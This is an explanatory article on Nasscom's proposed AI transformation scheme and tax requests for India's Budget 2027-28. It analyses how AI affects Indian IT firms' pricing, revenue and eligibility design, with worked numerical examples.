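# Nasscom's proposal for a government-backed AI transformation scheme in India's Budget 2027-28

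## Nasscom, the Indian IT industry and the Union Budget

Nasscom is the main trade association of India's technology industry. In November 2026 it asked the Indian government to start a three-year AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme in the Union Budget for 2027-28, the central government's annual statement of spending and tax changes. The scheme would give technology firms public support to develop and sell AI-based services and products and to retrain their staff. Nasscom also requested a cybersecurity programme for small firms and a set of tax changes. None of these requests is government policy.

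The requests reached the press on 23 November in Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026), which quotes the recommendations at some length. The Indian news agency IANS followed the next day with *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026), as did Free Press Journal with *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth*. Nasscom's own document does not seem to be public, so outsiders know it only through press reports that quote or summarise it. Two details, the 90-day limit for visiting foreign staff and the formula for employers' share costs, come from 林 (2026), *印度科技商會爭取三年AI轉型計畫 倡議放寬員工配股課稅*, a Taiwanese summary of a report in the Indian newspaper *Mint*.

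One lakh is 100,000 and one crore is 10 million. An employee stock option plan (ESOP) gives staff the right to buy their employer's shares at a price fixed in advance. Staff "exercise" the option when they buy the shares. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee shares once set conditions are met. MSMEs are micro, small and medium enterprises. A global capability centre (GCC) is an Indian unit that does technology, research or business work for its foreign parent company. A foreign company has a permanent establishment in a country when its presence there is substantial enough for that country to tax its business profits.

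| Request | Present rule | Change sought |
|---|---|---|
| AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme | New scheme | Three years of support for AI offerings "built and operated from India" and for retraining |
| Tax deduction for new jobs | Section 146 of the Income-tax Act, 2025 covers additional employees who earn up to ₹25,000 a month | Raise the ceiling to ₹1 lakh a month |
| Tax on ESOPs and RSUs in unlisted companies | Salary tax can fall due when the employee receives the shares, even if there is no way to sell them | Tax at sale, at listing or ten years after exercise, whichever comes first, on the lower of the benefit at exercise and the gain realised, with a cap per employee |
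| Employer's cost of ESOPs | No express deduction | An express deduction at exercise, equal to market value less the price the employee paid |
| Cybersecurity for MSMEs | New programme | A contributory programme with a capped initial allocation |
| Foreign staff and managers at GCCs | Their presence or duties can start a dispute over permanent establishment | Visits of up to 90 days in any 12 months would not create one; safeguards for cross-border managers |
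| Mergers and demergers | Tax neutrality is not assured for every type | No tax on qualifying reorganisations, including fast-track demergers |
| Tax disputes | A company deposits 10% of a disputed demand to hold off collection during an appeal | Faster appeals, refunds and stays of collection |

The rules on employee shares and tax disputes have already been eased slightly. Start-ups certified by the Inter-Ministerial Board, a government panel, can defer the tax on their employees' shares, though fewer than 4,000 hold the certificate, according to India TV (2026). Budget 2026-27 cut the deposit in tax disputes from 20% to 10%, a change that Nasscom welcomed in a statement carried by CIO&Leader's *Union Budget 2026 Signals India's Tech Moment*.

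### Whom Nasscom represents

Nasscom began in 1988 as the National Association of Software and Service Companies. Its *About us* page lists policy advocacy among the association's main aims, along with training, market development and member services, and puts membership at 397 companies in 1995-96. Nasscom had more than 3,500 members by February 2026, according to *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), the press release for its yearly industry review. Members range from AI start-ups to multinationals, including software product companies, engineering firms and global capability centres (GCCs).

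Nasscom's members vary widely in size. Nasscom's *Membership* groups companies by annual revenue. Start-ups with ₹2 crore or less join as associates, and the fee bands for regular members are ₹2 crore to ₹50 crore, ₹50 crore to ₹500 crore, and above ₹500 crore. A company in the top band has at least 250 times the revenue of the largest associate. Banks, venture capital firms, property companies and consultants that serve the industry can join as institutional members.

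These companies do not all want the same things from a Budget. The large exporters, such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, sell services to clients abroad and have the cash to fund their own AI investment. *Nasscom outlook* (Shrikanth, 2026) reports Nasscom's estimates that about 85% of the 25 largest providers ran agentic AI platforms (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) in 2025 and that about 70% pursued acquisitions to bring in AI expertise. The large exporters are listed, so a deferral for unlisted companies would not help their employees. A higher salary ceiling in section 146 could matter to them, because they hire in large numbers.

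Small service providers can more credibly claim hardship than large ones. According to Nasscom's account in Business Standard, they find it harder to finance AI development, hire specialists and release staff from client projects for training. They would gain the most from the scheme if its money reached them, but conditions suited to firms with large balance sheets and grant application departments would leave them with the least benefit.

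Start-ups pay staff partly in shares because they are short of cash, so their most direct interest in the submission is when those shares are taxed. GCCs usually work only for their parent companies, so help with selling AI products is of limited use to them. They are more concerned that the parent could be found to have a permanent establishment in India, which could be expensive. GCCs also compete with the exporters for engineers and sometimes for work. When a foreign bank moves software work into its own Indian centre, India keeps the jobs, but an outside supplier may lose the contract.

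The submission seems to include something for each of these groups of members, as is normal for a trade association. This makes it hard to tell from Nasscom's support for the whole list which items its members would push for if the Finance Ministry offered only one or two.

### The size of the industry

Nasscom estimates that the industry earned $315 billion in revenue in FY26 (April 2025 to March 2026), up 6.1% from $297 billion the year before. IT services brought in $149 billion, engineering and research services $63 billion, business process management (running clients' back-office and customer operations) $59 billion, software products $23 billion and hardware $21 billion. Nasscom puts revenue from AI at $10 billion to $12 billion, between 3% and 4% of the total.

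Exports rose 5.6%, from $233 billion in FY25 to $246 billion, while domestic sales grew 7.9% from a much smaller base. Exports made up 78% of all revenue. Shrikanth puts the share at 83.5%, but the two figures almost match if hardware, which India sells mostly at home, is excluded from the total. On either figure, the industry depends on foreign clients, so an Indian Budget can change its costs and taxes far more easily than the demand for its services.

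The industry employed 5.95 million people in FY26, about 135,000 (2.3%) more than a year earlier. Revenue grew more than twice as fast as the workforce, and revenue per worker rose from about $51,000 to about $53,000. GCCs account for a large part of the jobs. PIB's *Union Budget FY 2026-27* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, reports over 1,700 centres with more than 1.9 million staff as of FY24.

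Technology services made up 7% of India's GDP in FY26, according to KPMG (2026). *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (February 2026), from the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, gives nearly the same share but only about $265 billion of revenue. That revenue figure appears to use an earlier year's data and a narrower definition, since Nasscom's three service segments alone total $271 billion for FY26. According to PIB, services exports reached 10% of GDP in the first half of FY26, and software services make up over 40% of those exports. Software services exports are therefore worth roughly 4% of GDP, which helps explain why the finance minister holds a separate meeting with the sector.

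### How a request becomes law or spending

An industry body can put its case to the finance ministry in two ways. It can send written recommendations and discuss them with officials, and it can attend the pre-Budget consultations that the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, holds sector by sector. Neither kind of meeting binds the ministry. IANS's *FM Sitharaman chairs 1st pre-Budget consultation with leading economists* (2026) describes a meeting with officials, at which the Tax Research Unit of the Revenue Department heard a chamber of commerce ask for lower customs duties on fuels and raw materials. The minister's consultations for 2027-28 opened with economists on 16 November 2026. The IT sector had the sixth meeting, on 19 November, according to webindia123's *Finance Minister holds sixth pre-Budget consultation with IT sector* (2026). Employment and labour groups had the eighth the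 next day, by which time small firms and start-ups had also met the minister, according to IANS's *FM Sitharaman chairs pre-Budget consultation with employment, labour sectors* (2026).

The Budget speech comes next. Koli's *Union Budget 2027-28 Countdown Begins, Nirmala Sitharaman Holds Crucial Talks* gives the expected date as 1 February 2027, two months before the financial year begins on 1 April. From the speech onwards, tax changes and spending go through different processes.

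Tax changes are made through the Finance Bill, which the government introduces on the day of the Budget speech and which sets out the exact amendments. Parliament normally passes it before the new financial year, and the government can revise the text in the meantime. Nasscom uses this interval to make further requests. Its policy newsletter for February 2025 refers to another memorandum to the ministry after the speech (Nasscom, 2025). Once a new provision is in force, any taxpayer who meets the conditions can claim the benefit, and officials don't have to select recipients. Raising the ceiling in section 146 might take little more than changing one number. The request on employee shares needs much more drafting, because the law would have to define three tax events, a cap and safeguards against misuse.

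Parliament can also change tax law between Budgets. In August 2026 it was considering a bill to simplify a tax exemption, created by that year's Finance Act, for foreign companies that buy services from certain Indian data centres (IANS, *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem*, 2026). Other tax matters depend on rules and instructions that the tax authorities issue, so a measure announced in the Budget speech may need further action from them. Nasscom's (2025) summary of Budget 2025-26 noted that officials were still examining a safe harbour change announced in the previous year's Budget. The safe harbour is the profit margin that the tax authority accepts without dispute on services an Indian unit sells to its foreign group.

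A spending scheme requires further steps. The ministry in charge needs an allocation, which the Lok Sabha, the lower house, votes on as part of that ministry's demand for grants. Officials must then design and cost the scheme, and ministers, or the full Cabinet if the scheme is large, must approve it. Firms can apply once the ministry has published guidelines on who is eligible, what the money can be used for and how much they can request.

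Nasscom's requests divide between these routes as follows:

- **Allocation, approval and guidelines:** the AI scheme and the cybersecurity programme.
- **Finance Bill:** the section 146 ceiling, the timing of tax on employee shares, the employer's deduction for ESOP costs, and the treatment of mergers and demergers.
- **Finance Bill or official guidance:** the rules for foreign staff at GCCs, where India's tax treaties also define a permanent establishment, and the handling of disputes, part of which is a matter of how tax offices work.

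Promises in Budget speeches also vary in how firm they are. Nasscom's two accounts of Budget 2025-26 mention a fresh ₹10,000 crore for a fund that invests in start-up funds, but only a proposal to "explore" a similar fund for deep technology. Nasscom's request for its AI scheme is closer to the second. Business Standard quotes it as seeking "a Budget 2027-28 commitment to develop" the scheme, with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and the Finance Ministry designing the funding and implementation together with industry. Sitharaman could grant that request in full on 1 February without settling how much money there is, which firms qualify or when the three years begin. Granting the tax requests would leave far less, if anything, to decide before they took effect.

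### Official responses up to early December 2026

No public reply from the government to Nasscom's submission had surfaced by early December. The closest was an official statement on the consultations as a whole, which IANS's *Over 200 stakeholders from 13 sectors seek innovation-led growth in pre-Budget consultations* (2026) reported on 27 November. The statement gives the number of participants but no position on Nasscom's list. On 3 December, Business Today's *Union Budget 2027* (2026) still presented the proposals as what the IT industry wants. Finance ministers rarely comment on single requests before the Budget speech, so the lack of a reply is only weak evidence for or against the government adopting the proposals.

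Nasscom also competes with many other groups for the same money. Assocham, a general business chamber, wants a production-linked incentive scheme for robotics, which would pay manufacturers subsidies that rise with their output. The PHD Chamber of Commerce and Industry wants the customs duty on liquefied petroleum gas cut from 2.5% to zero.

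## How AI changes what Indian IT firms can charge for

According to Business Standard, Nasscom justifies its request for the AI scheme by arguing that agentic AI and generative AI (systems that produce text and code) are changing what clients want, how firms deliver it and how they charge. Nasscom says firms must therefore invest in new technology and retraining while still serving their existing clients. Company results and analysts' reports from 2026 support much of this argument, but they also suggest that prices have changed more than pricing methods, and that AI is only one of several reasons for the industry's slow growth.

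### Who gains when AI saves labour

Indian IT firms grew by selling skilled labour for less than clients would pay at home. A newsletter from the Indian stockbroker Zerodha describes the model as moving work that costs $150 an hour in New York to much cheaper engineers in Bengaluru, and hiring more of them to grow. When each engineer can do more, the effect on this model depends on the contract.

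The simplest kind of contract is time and materials. The client pays an agreed rate for every hour worked and bears the risk that the job takes longer than planned. If AI lets engineers finish sooner, the client's bill falls and the firm loses revenue. The firm can ask for a higher hourly rate to compensate, but the client has to agree.

In a fixed-price contract, the client pays one price for a defined piece of work, such as moving a bank's loan system to new software. The firm bears the cost of any overrun and keeps any saving, so savings from AI raise its profit until the next price negotiation, when an informed client will ask for a share of them.

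Under a managed services contract, which usually lasts several years, the firm runs something for the client to an agreed standard, such as a help desk or a payroll system. Who gains from AI depends on how the fee is set. With a flat annual fee, the firm keeps the saving until renewal, unless the contract obliges it to lower the price each year. With a fee per support request, the client can gain even if the fee never changes, because the firm has fewer requests to bill if AI fixes faults before users notice them.

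Suppose a team of 100 engineers bills 1,800 hours each a year at $30 an hour, or $5.4 million in total. If AI raises output per hour by 30%, the same work takes about 138,500 hours instead of 180,000, which is about 77 engineers. A firm that bills by time would then bring in about $4.15 million. To get back to $5.4 million, it would have to charge $39 an hour or sell the client 30% more work.

Now suppose the firm had agreed a fixed price of $5.4 million, and the client later asks for half the saving. The saved hours are worth about $1.25 million at the old hourly rate, so the price drops by $0.62 million to $4.78 million. To compare profits, assume each hour costs the firm $22.50 in pay and overheads, which gives it a 25% margin at the start.

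| $ million a year | Before AI | Time billing | Fixed price, half the saving passed on | Fixed price, nothing passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.40 | 4.15 | 4.78 | 5.40 |
| Cost | 4.05 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Profit | 1.35 | 1.04 | 1.66 | 2.28 |
| Margin | 25% | 25% | 35% | 42% |

When an IT firm and its client split the saving from AI, the firm's revenue falls but its profit rises. So weak revenue growth doesn't necessarily mean that AI is hurting the firm's owners.

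The table's profit figures are on the high side because they leave out the cost of the AI tools and assume that the firm finds other paid work for the 23 spare engineers or lets them go. As long as the firm keeps all 100 engineers without new work for the 23, its costs remain at $4.05 million. Profit is then $0.73 million if the two sides split the saving and $0.10 million with time billing. A firm with plenty of new work can therefore absorb the change far more easily than one with flat sales.

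Competition also limits how long the gain lasts. At renewal, a rival with the same tools and a 25% margin could bid $4.15 million, which is what the client would pay under time billing. A fixed price therefore delays the loss of revenue but doesn't prevent it, unless the firm has something its rivals can't easily copy.

### How far prices have fallen

BNP Paribas India examined the July to September results of five large and ten mid-sized Indian IT companies. It found that AI work is growing "even as clients demand pass-back of the productivity gains", which shrinks older contracts and adds to the pressure on prices (quoted in IANS, *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28*, 2026). This supports Nasscom's premise fairly directly, and the bank has no stake in the scheme.

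"AI deflation", the fall in revenue from existing work as AI makes it cheaper to do, is commonly estimated at 2% to 3% a year. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) gives this figure, and an April report in Deccan Herald gives the same range for traditional IT services over the next couple of years. At that rate, revenue from a fixed amount of work would take roughly nine to thirteen years to fall by the 23% in the time-billing example. The example may overstate the gain across a whole company, because much of the work isn't coding. Multi-year contracts also slow price changes, and firms keep part of the saving. The rate may not stay at 2% to 3% as the tools improve and old contracts come up for renewal.

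Company executives differ on how strong the pressure on prices is. Venu Lambu, chief executive of the mid-sized firm LTM, complained in October that price competition for traditional large deals was becoming "a bit unmanageable" (Business Standard, *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown*, 2026). Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the Indian firms, described its overall pricing as broadly stable and its AI work as more profitable than the company average (Dhruvaraj, *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion*, 2026). The broker Kotak Neo sees the AI-related pressure easing (EconoTimes, *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales*, 2026). Executives have reasons to reassure investors about prices, so Lambu's complaint probably deserves more weight than TCS's reassurance.

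The firms have responded in different ways. HFS Research's *TWILTCH growth returns, but an AI monetization gap is opening* (2026) compares seven providers on the basis of their January to March results:

- Infosys, TCS and LTM pass a measured share of the productivity gain to clients. LTM has reset prices at its largest financial client.
- Cognizant and Tech Mahindra are changing how they charge so as to keep more of the gain. Cognizant is trying prices based on tokens and on tiers of job role, while Tech Mahindra offers teams on outcome-based terms.
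- Wipro and HCLTech are packaging AI into products, which they can sell more like software than like labour.

These experiments support Nasscom's claim about commercial models, but they're still a small part of the business. Phil Fersht, the founder of HFS Research, said in July that most large deals were still traditional outsourcing agreements with AI added. His comments appear in *AI grows, but IT top line still lags* (2026), a press article that HFS Research reposted. He argued that clients use the expected productivity gains and fierce bidding to negotiate lower prices, while providers pay to build the new capabilities.

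### Results for July to September 2026

The large firms grew slowly in the quarter and mostly kept their profitability. The table's figures come from *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Growth is in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates, and the operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs.

| Company | Revenue growth over a year | Operating margin | Change in margin from the previous quarter |
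|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 2.8% | 24% | None |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21% | None |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% | Up 1.3 points |
| Wipro (growth for IT services only) | 0.6% | 16.5% | Up 0.5 points |
| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% | Up 0.4 points |

The constant-currency figures matter a great deal this year. In rupees, revenue rose by about 11% at both TCS and Infosys, and most of the difference comes from a weaker rupee. A weaker rupee also tends to raise margins, because the firms earn mainly in foreign currencies and pay most of their staff in rupees. HCLTech credits its internal use of AI with part of its better margin, and told analysts that it could "very effectively offset the AI-related deflation". That may be right, but the exchange rate makes it hard to tell from the accounts how much AI contributed. TCS's margin fell 1.2 points over the year even with this help. (Whether firms with margins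 like these need public money to adapt is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

Infosys cut its FY27 revenue growth forecast from 1.5–3% to 1–2%, according to IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore* (2026). It was the second cut in two quarters. Before the announcement, the broker Kotak Institutional Equities had estimated that acquisitions would supply about 1.7 points of the year's growth. If that estimate still holds, Infosys expects its organic revenue, which excludes newly acquired companies, to change by between -0.7% and +0.3%.

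BNP Paribas took a similar view of the wider group, judging that forecasts for organic growth had fallen by more than the headline cuts. It also said FY27 organic revenue was "likely to trail FY26", with acquisitions making up part of the shortfall. The phrase could mean that revenue will fall or only that it will grow more slowly. Companies now expect a recovery in FY28, when work on large new deals increases.

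New deals take a long time to show up as revenue. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that Infosys signed large deals worth $5.2 billion in the quarter, including one worth more than $2 billion over seven years. Spread evenly, that contract would bring in a little under $300 million a year, or about 1.4% of Infosys's current revenue. The company expects the contract to add over one percentage point to growth next year.

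Headcounts show little sign so far of a shrinking workforce. TCS had 598,056 employees at the end of September, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026), about 4,300 more than it reported for June and 4,700 more than a year earlier. The year-earlier figure of 593,314 was low, however, because it followed a fall of nearly 20,000 in a single quarter, according to the human resources publication People Matters. TCS had announced 12,000 layoffs in July 2025, according to The Week's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025). Infosys added about 4,500 people in the latest quarter and ended it with 332,542, only 551 more than a year earlier.

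Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs warns against treating the autumn hiring as a revival, since firms normally bring in campus recruits in the September and December quarters. He also sees "no material evidence" yet of changes in how these companies operate, earn or manage staff. The annual figures partly support his view. Revenue per employee grew by about 2% at TCS and a little over 1% at Infosys, far below the 30% in the worked example. Output per employee may have risen faster if prices were falling, but company accounts don't measure output.

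### Whether AI revenue adds to the total

TCS's annualised AI revenue was $3.1 billion in the September quarter, up from $2.6 billion in the June quarter, and made up just over 10% of its sales. Infosys put its AI share at 10.5%, up from 8.2%. HCLTech reported $219 million for the quarter from what it calls advanced AI, up 78% from a year earlier in constant currency. That was probably about 6% of its revenue. BasisPoint Insight's opinion column *India's Big IT Claims "AI-First", Disclosures Show Otherwise* argues that Wipro's disclosures are the weakest of the large firms' and criticises TCS for giving one overall number without tying it to particular products.

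These figures don't share a common definition. *Disclosing AI Revenue*, from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), describes companies as struggling to decide what counts. The research firm Forrester warns in *The AI Revenue Frontier* that early definitions tend to be broad, often including data modernisation, cloud set-up and advice on AI strategy as well as building AI systems. HCLTech's "advanced" category may be narrower than the measures at TCS and Infosys, so its lower share doesn't show that it is behind. Comparing one firm's figures over time is safer, if its definition stays the same.

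This comparison partly supports the pessimists. Infosys's total revenue grew 1.2% from the June quarter to the September quarter while its AI share rose by 2.3 points, so its revenue from everything else fell by about 1.3%. The same calculation for TCS, in dollars, gives a fall of about 1.5%. Part of these declines could be relabelling. If a firm adds an AI tool to an old contract and starts counting the contract as AI revenue, the figures look the same as if new work had replaced old.

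Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, was gloomier about the previous quarter's results. "The industry is reporting substitution and calling it momentum," he told the press, arguing that the older business is eroding faster than AI work arrives. Investors have also been pessimistic. Shares in the companies that BNP Paribas covers had fallen about 23% in 2026 before the latest results, then recovered by a median of 5%. Gogia's claim goes slightly further than the September figures support, because total revenue at each of the four largest firms was still higher than a year earlier, though only just at Wipro.

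Nasscom argued in June that AI will instead strengthen the industry, because companies have to put their systems in order before they can use it (Free Press Journal, *India's Tech Services Sector Set To Benefit From AI Revolution*, 2026). They need to modernise old applications, prepare their data, secure and govern the AI systems, and manage agents once these are running. By Nasscom's count, about a quarter of technology services companies had moved AI projects from trials into regular use. It estimates that agentic AI could add $300 billion to $400 billion of spending worldwide by 2030.

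There is evidence that clients want this work. TCS reports demand for tools that control the cost, performance and governance of AI agents, and says modernisation projects are offsetting AI-led productivity gains in some sectors. NITI Aayog also expects AI to shrink older service markets and open new ones. Its roadmap projects industry revenue of $500 billion to $580 billion in 2035, roughly twice the present level. The roadmap is not fully independent of Nasscom, since its expert council included a Nasscom senior vice-president and the heads of several IT firms.

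Nasscom's figure of $300 billion to $400 billion is an estimate of what clients worldwide might spend with any supplier, and Indian firms would win only part of it. If AI removes 2% to 3% a year from the three service segments' $271 billion of revenue until FY30, their annual revenue would be roughly $21 billion to $31 billion lower by then. Indian firms could make up the loss by winning about 5% to 10% of the new spending. That looks achievable, because NITI Aayog puts their present share of the global technology services market at nearly 20%.

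If deflation were 6% a year, the loss would be about $59 billion, and Indian firms would need 15% to 20% of the new spending to offset it. They would also have to win that spending in work where cheap labour is less of an advantage. According to HFS Research, HCLTech classes 40% of its market as "AI-disrupted", 55% as "AI-amplified" and only 5% as "AI-native", the newest kind of work. Nasscom's case that AI can enlarge the industry is plausible on present figures, but it depends on forecast spending that clients have not yet committed, while the price cuts are already happening.

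### Weak demand and work that moves in-house

AI can't explain the whole slowdown, because growth began to weaken when generative AI was still new. NITI Aayog's figures show Indian technology services growing at 11% to 13% a year from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic pushed clients to move online, and at 7% to 8% from 2022 to 2024. Growth at large Indian firms then slowed to between 3% and 5%. The think tank lists economic uncertainty in the main markets first among the causes of the decline up to 2024, ahead of early disruption from AI. Almost 60% of the sector's exports go to the United States, so cautious American clients can hold back the whole industry.

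Growth of 6% to 7% a year between 2015 and 2020 is a fairer benchmark than the pandemic boom. The four largest firms now average about 2%, four to five points lower. If AI deflation cuts growth by two to three points a year, it could account for roughly half of the difference. This estimate is rough because it compares four companies with a whole industry and ignores the new AI work that offsets some of the loss. Still, it suggests that the large firms would be growing slowly even without AI. The broker Motilal Oswal also blames interest rate rises, geopolitical tension and the wider economy, as well as AI, for clients' reluctance to start optional projects.

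Growth also varies more between companies and client industries than one would expect if AI alone were causing the slowdown. TCS's revenue from energy companies and utilities rose 5.7% over the year, while revenue from consumer businesses fell 1%, although AI tools are available for both. Tech Mahindra grew 7.2%, and the broker JM Financial expects mid-sized Indian firms to achieve double-digit organic growth in FY27. But some of this growth may be work won from larger rivals as clients cut their number of suppliers, which would make it weak evidence about the size of the market.

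The causes also reinforce each other. A client with a tight budget looks for savings and can make a good case that AI should lower the price. When demand was strong, the same client might have spent the saving on another project with the same supplier. Part of what firms call AI deflation could therefore ease when the economy improves.

The effect of GCCs is harder to measure, because company accounts don't separate revenue lost to clients' own centres from revenue lost to AI. The whole industry, in which Nasscom includes GCCs, grew 6.1% in FY26, well above the rates the largest suppliers now report. GCCs may explain part of that gap, and Nasscom president Rajesh Nambiar calls them a growth engine for the industry. But the two sets of figures cover different periods, and faster growth at mid-sized firms also explains some of the gap.

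Work can also move from a client's own centre to a supplier. On 1 October 2026 TCS announced that it would take over the Indian centre of Best Buy, the American electronics retailer. Such a deal adds to the supplier's revenue without any rise in the client's demand for technology, so it can make the supplier's growth look stronger than that of its market.

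## What the proposed scheme would pay for

Nasscom wants the scheme to help technology firms develop AI products and services that they can sell without charging by the hour. The scheme would run "for an initial three years", according to a passage from the submission that Business Standard quotes. MeitY and the Finance Ministry would design it with industry, so companies that hope to receive the money, or Nasscom on their behalf, would help write its rules.

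The support would cover the development and commercialisation of AI products. Development means designing, building and testing a product. Commercialisation means getting customers to pay for it, which includes running trials at a client's site, obtaining security certificates and employing sales staff. Commercialisation can cost a firm as much as building the product, particularly if the firm sells to foreign banks and insurers.

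Nasscom argues that firms must pay for retraining and reusable AI offerings before the new business models bring in any money, according to Free Press Journal. An IT services firm normally writes software for one client, who pays as the work proceeds and often owns the result. To sell the same software to ten clients, the firm usually has to pay for the first version itself.

A firm with 60 engineers might put six of them on a new product for six months. At $30 an hour and 1,800 hours a year, the figures used earlier for time billing, those six would otherwise bill clients $162,000 over that period. The firm would lose a tenth of its income for those six months and still have to pay the six salaries, whether or not the product sells.

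For smaller firms, Nasscom recommends shared technical facilities, specialist support and collaborative projects. Press reports don't give further details. A shared facility might, for example, be a test environment with computing power and realistic but invented client data. A specialist might be a machine-learning engineer or privacy lawyer whom several small firms use for a few weeks each. In a joint project, one firm could write software that reads documents while another connects it to clients' old systems. Such help would make development cheaper and specialists easier to find, but it would do little to replace the income a firm loses when its own engineers stop billing clients.

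Nasscom has changed its approach by asking for new spending. It described its proposals for the previous Budget as revenue neutral and said they sought no new incentives, according to Outlook Business' *Budget 2026*. The AI scheme can't be revenue neutral, at least in its first years, because the government would have to spend money before it collected any extra tax.

### Four ways to charge for one product

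The passage in Business Standard names four kinds of revenue: licence, subscription, usage-based and outcome-linked. To see how they differ, imagine an AI agent that an Indian firm sells to an insurer. The agent reads each claim, checks it against the policy, asks the customer for missing documents and proposes a payment. It passes doubtful claims to a human. The insurer receives 200,000 claims a year, and the agent settles 80% of them without human help. The firm could charge in any of these ways (the prices are invented):

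- With a licence, the insurer pays ₹6 crore once for the right to run the software on its own computers. Over three years, that comes to ₹2 crore a year.
- With a subscription, the insurer pays ₹2 crore a year for access, however many claims arrive. The supplier runs the software.
- With usage-based pricing, the insurer pays ₹100 for every claim that the agent handles.
- With outcome-linked pricing, the insurer pays ₹125 for every claim that the agent settles without human help, and nothing for the others.

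The supplier earns the same amount in an ordinary year, but its revenue differs once the number of claims or the agent's quality changes.

| Supplier's revenue, ₹ crore a year | 200,000 claims, 80% settled | 300,000 claims, 80% settled | 200,000 claims, 60% settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, spread over three years | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Subscription | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Usage-based | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
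| Outcome-linked | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Suppose each claim costs ₹40 in computing and model fees. If a flood pushes the number of claims to 300,000, the running cost rises from ₹0.8 crore to ₹1.2 crore. A supplier paid by subscription absorbs the increase, so its surplus falls from ₹1.2 crore to ₹0.8 crore. With usage-based pricing, its surplus rises to ₹1.8 crore. Under a licence, the insurer runs the software and pays the running cost.

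Outcome-linked pricing also exposes the supplier to the agent's mistakes. If the agent settles only 60% of claims, the surplus drops from ₹1.2 crore to ₹0.7 crore. Both sides must also agree on what counts as a result. An agent could settle 100% of claims by approving every one, so a sensible contract would require the supplier to return the fee when the insurer finds that a payment was wrong.

None of the four kinds of revenue depends on how many hours engineers work, which is presumably why Nasscom chose them. But they're a poor test of whether a firm has built an AI product. An outsourcing firm that charges insurers for each claim its clerks process also earns usage-based revenue. If the ministries made the kind of revenue the main condition, a firm could qualify by rewriting the payment clause of an old contract.

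The scheme would support development and commercialisation, "including" offerings that earn these revenues. Because Nasscom's wording doesn't make such revenues a condition, a fixed-price AI project could still qualify.

### What counts as "built and operated from India"

This phrase is the only geographical condition in the press accounts. A team in Pune can operate a product from India even if it runs on servers in Ohio, so the phrase most naturally implies a test of where people work. The ministries could instead test where the servers are, who owns the company or how much of the revenue stays in India, and their choice could determine whether the claims agent qualifies.

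A firm can build an agent without training its own model, by writing software around one that it rents or downloads. For example, the claims agent might use an American model, with the supplier paying the model's developer ₹25 out of each ₹100 it charges. On a plain reading, the agent would still qualify, because Indian engineers built it and the Indian firm keeps three quarters of the revenue. It would not qualify if the scheme required an Indian model.

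Requiring an Indian model would help the companies that develop such models but hurt application firms whose foreign clients prefer a different one. A minimum share of Indian value would be a compromise. Indian procurement rules already work this way, giving the strongest preference to suppliers with at least 50% local content, and the agent would meet that threshold.

The location of the servers causes more trouble for exporters. An American insurer may insist that its customers' medical records stay in the United States. The supplier would then run the agent in an American data centre, while its staff in India update it, check its decisions and repair faults. The product would qualify if "operated" refers to the staff, but not if it refers to the servers, whose location the Indian firm can't change. NITI Aayog lists data localisation (rules that keep data within a country) among the growing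 pressures on the industry. Because the United States is the industry's main export market, a test based on server location could exclude many of the products Nasscom wants to promote.

The government used a stricter test in Budget 2026-27, when it offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until March 2047 on global services run from Indian data centres. According to Mondaq's *Union Budget 2026 big bets in tech*, the data centre had to come under an approved scheme, be notified by MeitY, and be owned and operated by an Indian company. By August, IANS reported, there was already a bill to simplify the exemption. Location was essential to that tax holiday because its purpose was to attract data centres to India, but it matters much less for a scheme about selling software abroad.

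Tools that a GCC builds for internal use seem to fall outside the scheme. The Indian centre of a foreign insurer, for example, could build the same claims agent for its parent. Indian engineers would build and operate it, and the parent would typically own the software and pay the centre's costs plus a margin. But the agent would not be commercialised, and Free Press Journal describes the intended beneficiaries as Indian technology services companies.

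The wording doesn't quite settle whether a global capability centre (GCC) would qualify. A GCC is often an Indian company in law, and it could charge its parent a yearly subscription. The ministries could exclude these payments by counting only sales to unrelated customers. Without such a rule, Indian taxpayers might subsidise software that belongs to a foreign insurer.

### Choices left to the ministries

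Press reports of the submission give no total cost, form of support, eligibility rule, cap per firm, rule on ownership or measure of success. These details will largely determine who benefits. Nasscom may have covered some of them in the submission itself, but it asked the ministries to design the funding, which suggests that it had not settled at least that part.

If the government provided ₹1,000 crore over three years and divided it equally among Nasscom's 3,500 or so members, each would get about ₹29 lakh, or less than ₹10 lakh a year. That wouldn't pay for one experienced AI engineer. If 200 firms shared the money, each would get ₹5 crore, which is enough to build a serious product. A modest budget would therefore push the ministries towards selecting a few firms, and officials would have to judge which AI products are likely to sell.

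The form of support is also open. IANS called the scheme a "fund" in its headline, but the reported text doesn't commit the government to one. A ₹1 crore grant would cost the government the full amount, while an interest-free loan of the same size, repaid after five years, would cost about ₹38 lakh if the government could have earned 10% a year on the money. Losses from defaults would add to the cost of the loans.

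A tax deduction would help only firms with taxable profits, and payment after a product reaches the market would help only those that can finance the work until then. Both would tend to miss the small providers that Nasscom describes as short of finance.

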